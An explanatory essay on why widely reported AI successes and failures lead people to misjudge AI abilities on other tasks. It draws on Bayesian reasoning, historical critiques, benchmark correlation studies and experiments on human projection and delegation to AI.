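# How headline AI achievements lead people to misjudge what AI can do on other tasks

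## How a result on one task becomes a belief about another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems tend to make the news when they do something difficult, such as beating a champion at a board game, passing the bar exam, or proving a previously unproven theorem. Most people who read such news have little interest in the game or the theorem itself. They want to know whether the system could do other tasks, such as checking a contract, reading a scan, or doing a colleague's job. The news seldom covers that, so they infer it from the result. Their inferences are sometimes sound, but they often overestimate the system, and after news of a blunder they can greatly underestimate it.

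A headline result is a widely reported AI success on one game, exam, benchmark or open problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A capability belief is a person's estimate of how likely an AI system is to do a given task well. Overgeneralization means raising or lowering a capability belief about one task by more than the evidence from another task supports. It isn't overgeneralization to become a little more confident that a chatbot can explain what a lease is after reading that it passed a law exam.

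People draw at least four inferences from headline results:

- From one task to another: the system plays chess better than anyone alive, so it would make a good military planner.
- From a test to real use: it passed a medical exam, so it will give patients good advice.
- From a best result to everyday reliability: it solved a famous problem once, so it will get routine calculations right every time.
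- From a present result to a forecast: it reads some X-rays well today, so hospitals will need no radiologists in ten years.

One sentence in a newspaper can contain all four, but each can fail without the others. For example, a system might do well in a hospital trial and still make a mistake one time in fifty.

### Why the inference works for people

Judging how well a person will do one task from how well they did another is mostly sensible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) gives some everyday examples. If a stranger in a foreign city confidently gives a visitor directions in the visitor's language, it seems worth asking the same stranger how to pay on the bus. If a shop assistant sends a customer who wants an electrical fitting to the garden tools, the customer asks somebody else the next question. In each case, people infer someone's wider competence from one performance, and everyone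 gets years of practice at doing this.

Judging a person's ability on one task from their performance on another works because human abilities are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and people who have one skill of a trade usually have the rest because they learned them together. Professional exams depend on this. No exam could cover everything a lawyer will do in a career, so examiners set questions that a person without the rest of the training would probably get wrong.

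How far should a pass move a belief? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an exact answer. Let B be the statement that a candidate can do task B, and let "pass" mean that the candidate passes exam A. Then

P(B | pass) = P(pass | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(pass | B) × P(B) + P(pass | not B) × P(not B)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(B) is the prior, the estimate before anyone sees the exam result. P(pass | B) and P(pass | not B), the likelihoods, are how often candidates pass if they can do B and if they cannot.

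Suppose the prior is 30%, so 300 of 1,000 candidates can do B. Suppose also that 90% of those who can do B pass the exam, as do 20% of those who cannot. Then 270 candidates from the first group and 140 from the second pass, so 66% of those who pass (270 of 410) can do B. If 70% of those who cannot do B pass instead, the second group supplies 490 passes, and only 36% of those who pass (270 of 760) can do B. Passing the same exam looks just as impressive, but it now raises the probability that a candidate can do B by about six percentage points instead of thirty-six.

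The mistake is to apply human likelihoods to a machine. Someone who hears that an AI system passed, and moves from 30% to 66% when the 70% figure is the right one for AI systems, has overgeneralized by 30 points. Their arithmetic may be correct, and the 20% figure may even be right for every candidate they have met.

One reason a machine might pass A without being able to do B is shortcut learning, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes as picking up statistical associations in the training data that yield correct answers, sometimes for the wrong reasons. Another is that examiners rely on human limits without thinking about it. A person can memorize only so many past papers, while a system trained on an enormous body of text may have seen questions much like most of those on the exam. Still, the 70% is invented for the example,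 and for some pairs of tasks the machine's figure could be as low as the human one, or lower. Researchers have to measure whether AI scores share a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind results on many benchmarks.

### The first-step fallacy

Complaints about this kind of reasoning are nearly as old as the field. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) tried to explain why so many early machine translation researchers had felt that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved a large number of problems quite quickly, and their programs turned Russian, German or French into rough English that an expert reader could often use. But those were the simplest problems, and the few left over were very hard. Anyone who counted solved problems would have thought machine translation was near its goal, when its output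 was still far worse than an experienced translator's work.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the complaint to AI as a whole. Two leading researchers had defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits the name "first-step fallacy" to Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes a later definition of the fallacy as the claim that AI research has been inching along a continuum from the start, with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

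If playing checkers and understanding a story lie on a continuum, differing only in degree, then success at checkers is some evidence that a machine could understand stories. Dreyfus thought they differed in kind. Programs of the time did well at rote association, such as looking up words one by one in a dictionary, and at formal problems small enough to solve by calculating every possibility. Dreyfus saw no basis for researchers' expectation that this success would extend to everyday language, where meaning depends on context, or to games like chess, where the number of possible sequences of moves grows too quickly to calculate them all.

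By Bayes' rule, success at a first step should only slightly raise the estimated chance that a project will reach its goal, because projects that later stall usually manage the first step too. This argument doesn't establish how far off the goal is, or that it is out of reach.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This early observation, known as Moravec's paradox, concerns which tasks are harder, while Dreyfus's objection concerned the distance between tasks. Mitchell contrasts the paradox with the natural assumption that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and computers. Like Moravec, Mitchell explains it by evolution. People have a billion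 years of inherited experience behind seeing and moving, and are mostly unaware of how much work these involve, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, suggests that the pattern surprises people because they judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo the rest. Picking out the cats in a photograph looks easy because almost everybody can do it, while multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally looks hard because hardly anyone can. Yet computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s and did not match people at outlining the cats until the 2010s. If Erdil is right, headline results are a particularly poor basis for human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. Winning a chess title or passing a difficult exam makes news because so few people can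 do it, and that rarity may reflect differences between people more than anything about the task.

The paradox is not a reliable rule, though, and a task that is hard for people is not necessarily easy for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it, and that the usual examples come from a lopsided sample. Many tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, but nobody discusses them. Many others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks are bound to suggest that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. Computer vision was also a standard example of something hard for machines until object recognition improved sharply around 2012.

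This criticism seems right as an objection to using the paradox to forecast which ability comes next. Erdil uses it that way, expecting AI to take over mathematics and software before plumbing and car repair, but admits that the picture is speculative and rejects the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. For judging a headline result, the critic and Erdil both give reason to doubt that a task's difficulty for people, whether treated as a direct or an inverse guide to its difficulty for a machine, can replace measuring what the machine does.

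### Performance and competence

According to Brooks, when people hear that an AI system has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who performed it. His example is a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can say what the photograph shows can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could join in. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could caption the photograph but couldn't answer such questions.

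That example is now out of date, since current systems that take both images and text handle such questions easily. But it fairly described the systems of its day, and readers who inferred other abilities from the caption were wrong about them. An earlier essay by Brooks (2015), *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, makes the same point with chess. Programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human had ever reached, but unlike much weaker human players, they could not explain why a type of move was good, or teach a pupil except by serving as a sparring partner.

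The words used to describe AI results make it easier to generalize from one task to another. Brooks uses the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "learn" and "understand", which cover many different abilities. A researcher shows that a program has one of these abilities, and the word appears in a headline without that limit. Benchmark names can have the same effect. Mitchell cites the General Language Understanding Evaluation and a reading-comprehension dataset, on which the best systems outscored the human comparison group, usually paid online workers. This led to headlines about computers getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, which people who saw only the headlines could not have known.

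### The mirror error

The same habit works in reverse. A chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, and a user decides it must be bad at summarizing a contract. This would be reasonable about a person, for the same reason it is reasonable to give up on the shop assistant. Suppose the user initially saw a 30% chance that the chatbot could summarize the contract, and that among people, 1% of those who can summarize a contract would fail the counting task, against 20% of those who cannot. One failure then cuts the estimate to 2%. Now suppose that among AI systems the two figures are 30% and 40%, because systems of all kinds often miscount letters. The same failure should lower the estimate only to 24%. These numbers are invented too, but jagged performance, meaning success on tasks people find hard together with failure on tasks people find easy, would produce a gap like this.

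Ada Lovelace described both errors in 1843, writing about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine* quotes her warning that with any new subject we tend first "to overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable", and then, by a natural reaction, to undervalue it.

Critics of AI optimism provide some good examples of the reaction. Bar-Hillel argued from the failures of early translation programs that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Dreyfus fairly noted in 1965 that no chess program played even decent amateur chess, but his conclusion that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do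 was unjustified. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed another of Dreyfus's arguments, that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robot arms have since done.

These people were sensible and largely right about the systems in front of them. Their mistake was to forecast from a present result, in this case a failure rather than a success. A stalled project is weak evidence of eventual failure, much as a first step is weak evidence of eventual success, because projects that succeed often stall along the way. Brooks mentions that many researchers were sure backpropagation had no future, though this training method became the basis of deep learning some thirty years later.

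### What would show that a belief is an overgeneralization

Showing that someone has overgeneralized from a headline result requires three pieces of evidence: a stated belief about a particular task, a link between that belief and the headline result, and a measurement of how the system performs on that task.

Dreyfus documents a case from the 1950s in which researchers put both their belief and their basis for it in writing. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The next year Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that existing programs needed only "moderate extrapolation" to reach the power required for discovering such a theorem and composing serious music. They based this claim on their experience with logic and chess programs. In 1960 their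 chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. When the ten years ended, no computer had proved such a theorem, and it took another three decades for one to beat the world chess champion.

Most cases are less clear. Often there is no evidence that the headline result caused the belief, because a person who expects a great deal of AI may have got the idea from films, an advertisement or using a chatbot at work. The best way to test for a link is an experiment in which researchers show the result to some people but not others, then compare their beliefs. Researchers can also measure the wrong thing. They need to measure the system the belief was about, as it was when the person held the belief and under the conditions the person had in mind. A belief that was too high in March was still wrong then, even if a newer system makes it accurate by December.

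A wrong prediction also doesn't show by itself that someone reasoned badly. In the first version of the exam example, a third of the candidates who pass cannot do B, so a person who reasons perfectly and says 66% will still often see a candidate fail at B. To show that 66% was too high, a critic needs many such predictions to compare with what happened, or independent evidence about the likelihoods. In Simon's case, independent evidence was available at the time in the recorded games of a program that played legal but poor chess.

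People can also be wrong about the headline result itself. In the early 1960s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice. Dreyfus found the proof attributed to Pappus, who lived around the year 300.

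## How closely AI performance on different tasks goes together

When an AI system passes exam A, how much more confident we should be that it can do task B depends on how often systems that can't do B also pass A. For most pairs of tasks, nobody knows that rate. But researchers have many benchmark scores, and they can check whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

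They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is a small invented one, with scores in percent.

| Model | Year | Law questions | Coding tasks | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 2024 | 50 | 20 | 16 |
| C | 2024 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 80 | 36 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 70 | 30 |

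The usual way to compare two columns is to compute their correlation, r, from each score's distance to its column's average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a model's scores on the two benchmarks, x̄ and ȳ are the column averages, and Σ means adding up over all the models. The result is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line trend, and negative if models strong on one benchmark tend to be weak on the other. For law and counting, it is 900 ÷ √(1,750 × 648), or 0.85. It is 0.90 for law and coding, and 0.89 for coding and counting. A rank correlation is the same calculation using each model's rank on each benchmark instead of its score.

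When every correlation is positive, a single number per model can summarize most of the table. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If three columns were uncorrelated, the best such sum would account for a third of the variation. In the invented table, it accounts for 92%. Researchers call this sum, the first principal component, a general factor.

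The idea of a general factor comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 to explain the correlations between people's mental test scores. The first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists still argue over whether the general factor reflects a single underlying ability or is only a convenient summary of the scores, and the same doubt applies to AI.

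### What the studies found

In the first study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models and identified three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), used 591 models and 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they also needed a second factor, for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Separate factors can be correlated, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to.

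More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 15. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

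This supports inferring from one task to another. If ordinary scores also correlated at 0.68, a model one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average in mathematics would be expected to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation above average in coding. A reader who learns that a new chatbot leads a physics benchmark can reasonably expect it to be near the top in programming too, and would be wrong to ignore the result.

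Epoch AI relies on this agreement for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so the method compares the difficulty of two benchmarks using the models tested on both. A model then scores higher on the index for doing better on harder benchmarks. Models released years apart can share the scale even if every benchmark used to test the older one has since become too easy to be useful. But the scale's units are a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

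### Better and good enough

Someone who knew only that model F has the highest law score in the invented table could reasonably guess that it counts objects better than model A. That guess would be right, since F scores 30% on counting and A scores 10%. But a score of 30% is still far too low to trust F to count the stock in a warehouse.

The correlation didn't reveal this because its formula subtracts each column's average. Adding 50 points to every counting score would turn models that are useless at counting into fairly good counters, but the correlation would still be exactly 0.85. The general factor also doesn't reflect average scores. It helps a buyer choose between models, but most people who read about a headline result are deciding whether to delegate a task at all, either by letting an AI system do it or by accepting its output in place of their own work.

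Engineers have long distinguished between how a system performs on a test and how reliably it will work in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a benchmark score as a summary of behavior on selected tasks under a scoring procedure, and reliability as the probability that a service will work without failure in future use under stated conditions. A score can help estimate reliability only if the test tasks match the intended use or a good argument connects the two.

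### Scores that rise together over time

Another problem with the invented table is that its correlation of 0.85 comes entirely from the later models being better at both tasks. Among models from the same year, law and counting scores are uncorrelated. The three models from 2024, for example, scored 40, 50 and 60 on law and 10, 16 and 10 on counting. Similarly, children's heights correlate with their vocabularies largely because older children are taller and know more words.

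One remedy is to subtract each year's average from that year's scores and recompute the correlations. Counting's correlations with law and coding then drop to zero, while law and coding still correlate at 0.5. The first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 50%.

Krakauer made a similar correction to the real scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Before the correction, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line, which reduced the share to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. The weakest, at 0.47, was between grade-school arithmetic problems and doctoral-level science questions. The passage of time therefore explains some of the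 general factor, but a strong one remains after the correction.

The link between AI performance on different tasks may be getting weaker. On four of the benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models specialized in long reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group, with just four models, is far too small to settle the matter.

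Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two possible reasons why a general factor exists. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve their model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a record in mathematics would be a reason to expect more of a model on untested tasks in general if the world is deep, and only on those the developer has also worked on if it is contingent.

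Epoch AI found a little evidence that how closely performance on different tasks goes together depends on what developers choose to train for. In its larger and patchier collection of scores, a general factor accounted for about half the variation, and a second factor, of borderline statistical significance, separated Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 from the rest. Those models were unusually good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and unusually bad at vision and advanced mathematics, which fitted what Anthropic was known to be working on. A better test would be whether scores on an unusual skill that no developer has trained for also follow the general factor. That is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

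The correlations describe general-purpose language models on the kinds of tasks people build benchmarks for. They don't cover programs that only play Go, or most of the things people do at work. Even within one field, models can differ in which tasks they manage. On the coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the two leading models differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. On *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal mathematics, the stronger of two models usually does solve nearly everything the weaker one does.

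### What language models find hard

A general factor can coexist with jagged performance, because a strong model may still fail at something that any person with the same strengths would find trivial. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the best early explanation of these failures in *Embers of autoregression*. Because language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text, they predicted that models would do worse when a task, its input or its correct answer was rare in such text, even on tasks where rarity should make no difference.

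Shift ciphers are a good example. Decoding one means moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so anyone who can decode a shift of 13 can decode a shift of 12. But internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while hardly anybody uses 12. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Even with a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. In a sentence about names being "chanted" for security reasons, it wrote "changed" instead.

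McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer). In a cipher, only one answer fits the input, so the first term should determine the answer. But if a model's estimate of that term is slightly off, several answers remain plausible, and the second term biases the model toward whichever is most common in ordinary text.

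Anyone who assumed that GPT-4's abilities go together as a person's do would have read far too much into one success with a shift of 13. The results don't show that language models cannot decode ciphers. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for the models. They mostly asked for an answer directly, and they note that models often do much better when prompted to work step by step. Claude 3, one of the five models they tested, already handled some of the rare shifts well.

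In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They graded the questions by how hard people would find them. The models made more mistakes on harder questions, so people are partly right to expect models to struggle with what people find hard. But even on the easiest questions, users could not count on a correct answer. Newer models in these families also answered more of the questions than older ones did, and many of the extra answers were wrong.

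### Right once and right every time

Those models are long out of date, but a milder form of the problem persists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. In one, the model must look at a group of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

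Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four, each with an original and three close variants, and gave each prompt to a model several times. On a single try, the top five models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Part of this drop would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. It is therefore risky to infer everyday reliability from a best result, even on a task as easy as counting mugs.

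The exam is a collection of likely weak spots, so these figures don't give a general error rate on easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five slightly older models had failed it in four tries and a failure would look absurd for such a capable system. AI is less likely to fail on most of a user's everyday requests.

The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less there than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. Simple questions in plain text now reveal failures much less often than they used to. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to report that people without special knowledge outperformed every model tested,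 but that sentence has since been crossed out.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The fastest recent reversal was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it. People can solve all the games, but leading models scored below 1% when *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) came out in March.

That figure was easy to misread. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs to finish each level compared with people, so a model that finishes only after a very long search earns little credit. When every model scores near zero, we also can't tell from the scores whether the games require a separate ability, because there are no differences between models to correlate with anything else.

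*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, made this kind of mistake about ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series. Language models were scoring above 90% on many parts of a standard test of knowledge and below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey took this as proof that broad knowledge and flexible reasoning were "orthogonal", or unrelated. But a gap between two scores isn't evidence about their correlation. In the invented table, Model F scores 90% in law and 30% in counting, even though law and counting scores correlate at 0.85 across the models. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

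ARC-AGI-3 shows the same pattern. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in early September by the benchmark's organizer, ARC Prize, gives the model two very different scores. In the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In a setup adapted to OpenAI's system, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same level of effort and 99.9% at its best. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one. Another of Mowshowitz's posts that month gives a higher standard score, 79%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

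Anyone who concluded in March that language models could not learn an unfamiliar game made the opposite error, inferring too much from a failure. This became obvious about six months later, after the models had improved sharply. The March results showed only that the models of that time played these games very badly. The improvement could have come from a rise in general ability or from work aimed at this sort of puzzle, but the prediction was wrong in either case.

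By September, readers could also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated and gives the 99.9% score. Changing only how the model kept track of its own work moved the result by more than 35 points, but many readers would take the 99.9% as a property of the model. A user whose software handles memory more crudely may get something closer to the lower score.

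GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on unfamiliar games didn't make it dependable on other tasks, either. Mowshowitz, whose review draws on many users' reactions, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that it also had the highest consistent score on that exam, 92.4%, which means it still made at least one mistake in about one in thirteen families of easy questions.

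## Experiments on whether people expect AI to find the same things hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) ran three experiments to test whether people expect AI to find the same things hard as humans do, an expectation they call human projection. This expectation can mislead people when an AI system solves hard puzzles but fails easy questions.

### Why an easy failure seems so informative

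Dreyfuss and Raux begin with how people judge each other. In their "ability model", a person has a single level of ability in a subject, θ, and each problem has a difficulty, δ. The chance of solving a problem rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Test designers often use a formula with these properties:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

For example, a strong student might solve 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 60% and 20%. These invented numbers fit the formula. If a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, Bayes' rule gives these estimates after the student attempts one problem:

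| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 75% |
| Success on an easy problem | 60% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% |

The teacher's opinion of a student changes most when the student solves a hard problem or fails an easy one. A strong student is three times as likely as a weak one to solve a hard problem, but only 1.5 times as likely to solve an easy one. A weak student is four times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one.

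For AI, Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people mix what they know about human difficulty with what they know about the system:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1. Someone with λ = 1 assumes that AI systems struggle with exactly what people struggle with. That can be a reasonable guess for a person who knows little about the system, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. It misleads people when how hard they find a problem is a poor guide to whether the system will get it wrong. If a system fails a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, a failure on an easy problem is no worse a sign of its ability than a failure on a hard one.

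### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

To test for projection, the researchers gave adults online 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each question's human difficulty as the share of these adults who got it wrong. The adults answered 67% correctly on average, while GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model they tested in August 2023, answered 82% correctly. GPT-3.5's results did not correlate significantly with human difficulty. It failed close to a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

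Next, 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person had done, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried ten questions and gave the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

On average, participants expected people to get 64% of questions right and ChatGPT 80%, both within three points of the actual scores. But they overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. They gave it about a 90% chance of correctly answering the questions people find easiest and about 65% for the hardest. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, predictions fell by 0.67 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT.

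Participants' predictions barely indicated which questions ChatGPT had got right. They accounted for 39% of the variation in people's success rates, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's answers. Part of that gap arises because a single right-or-wrong answer is harder to predict than an average over about 40 people.

Predictions for ChatGPT may have fallen less steeply with difficulty because participants only partly projected human difficulty onto it. Or they might have projected it fully but thought that computers are better at mathematics. That would also make the decline gentler, since an able student's results fall off less on questions like these. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people. Their predictions for people fell by 0.35 points per point of difficulty, nearly the same as the predictions for ChatGPT, so higher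 expectations of computers probably explain much of the difference.

The researchers also tested how people revise their beliefs. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a person, had solved a hard question. They then saw whether the same AI or person had solved a different question, and estimated again. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), registered before the experiment, predicted that success on a hard question would raise the estimate more than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy question would lower it more than failure on a hard one. According to the registration, participants made estimates only about hard questions because their estimates for ChatGPT on easy ones already averaged over 90%, which left little room for a rise.

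Both predictions held, but difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success. Each extra point of difficulty added 0.16 points to the rise in participants' estimates after ChatGPT succeeded, and took 0.08 points off the fall after it failed. Given the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard questions, a success on a hard question raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For people, the corresponding gaps were about 16 and 11 points. Most headline results are successes on hard tasks, so the finding about successes, which has the stronger support, is the one that applies to them.

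People seem to project their own choices onto AI, as well as their sense of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants predicted the choices of generative AI and of other people. They projected their own choices onto both about equally strongly, but predicted other people much more accurately. Vafa and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues have tested a separate question, whether beliefs about AI formed in mathematics carry over to other subjects.

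### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Projection can also distort decisions about which tasks to give to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a firm that has one easy task and one hard task, and can give each to people or to an AI system. The firm knows how good people are at both, but learns about the AI only by using it. It also believes that the AI has a single level of ability and that the task that is harder for people is also harder for the AI.

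Suppose the AI is better at the hard task and people are better at the easy one. If the firm tries the AI on the hard task first, it sees the AI outperform people, concludes that the AI has more ability than they do and must be better at the easy task too, and gives it both tasks. If the firm starts with the easy task, it concludes that the AI has less ability than people and stops using it. In this model, using the AI for just one task is never stable, even when it would be most profitable. Using it for neither task can always be stable, because a firm that never tries the AI gets no evidence that would change its mind.

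Economists call this kind of stable outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The firm makes the best choice given its belief, and its belief fits the results it sees as closely as its mistaken assumptions allow.

The researchers chose easy problems that people solved more often than the AI, and hard problems that the AI solved more often than people. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants delegated 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI, and saw each result. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. For some participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, the AI was described as a "black box", without any human references. The researchers expected participants to project human difficulty less onto the black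 box.

Of the 59 participants who worked with Morgan, 34% ended up using the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 who had the black box. The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, and 55% made it with Morgan, compared with 73% with the black box. So even with the humanlike AI, most participants learned to divide the work, which they would not have done under full projection. Using the AI for everything was also a fairly small mistake here. It would solve about 13 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 14 for the best division and 10 for people alone.

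Those percentages make the benefit of the black box look more certain than it is. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people. They then ran the smaller sample with the problems labelled "grade school" and "high school". The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers controlled for this.

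### Wrong answers from a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so the answers are sound, but it sometimes picks one written for a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person would more easily make the first mistake.

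Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real exchanges in which parents asked the same thing and Dewey gave equally useless answers. Other parents rated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more understandable mistakes, and the rest saw the stranger ones.

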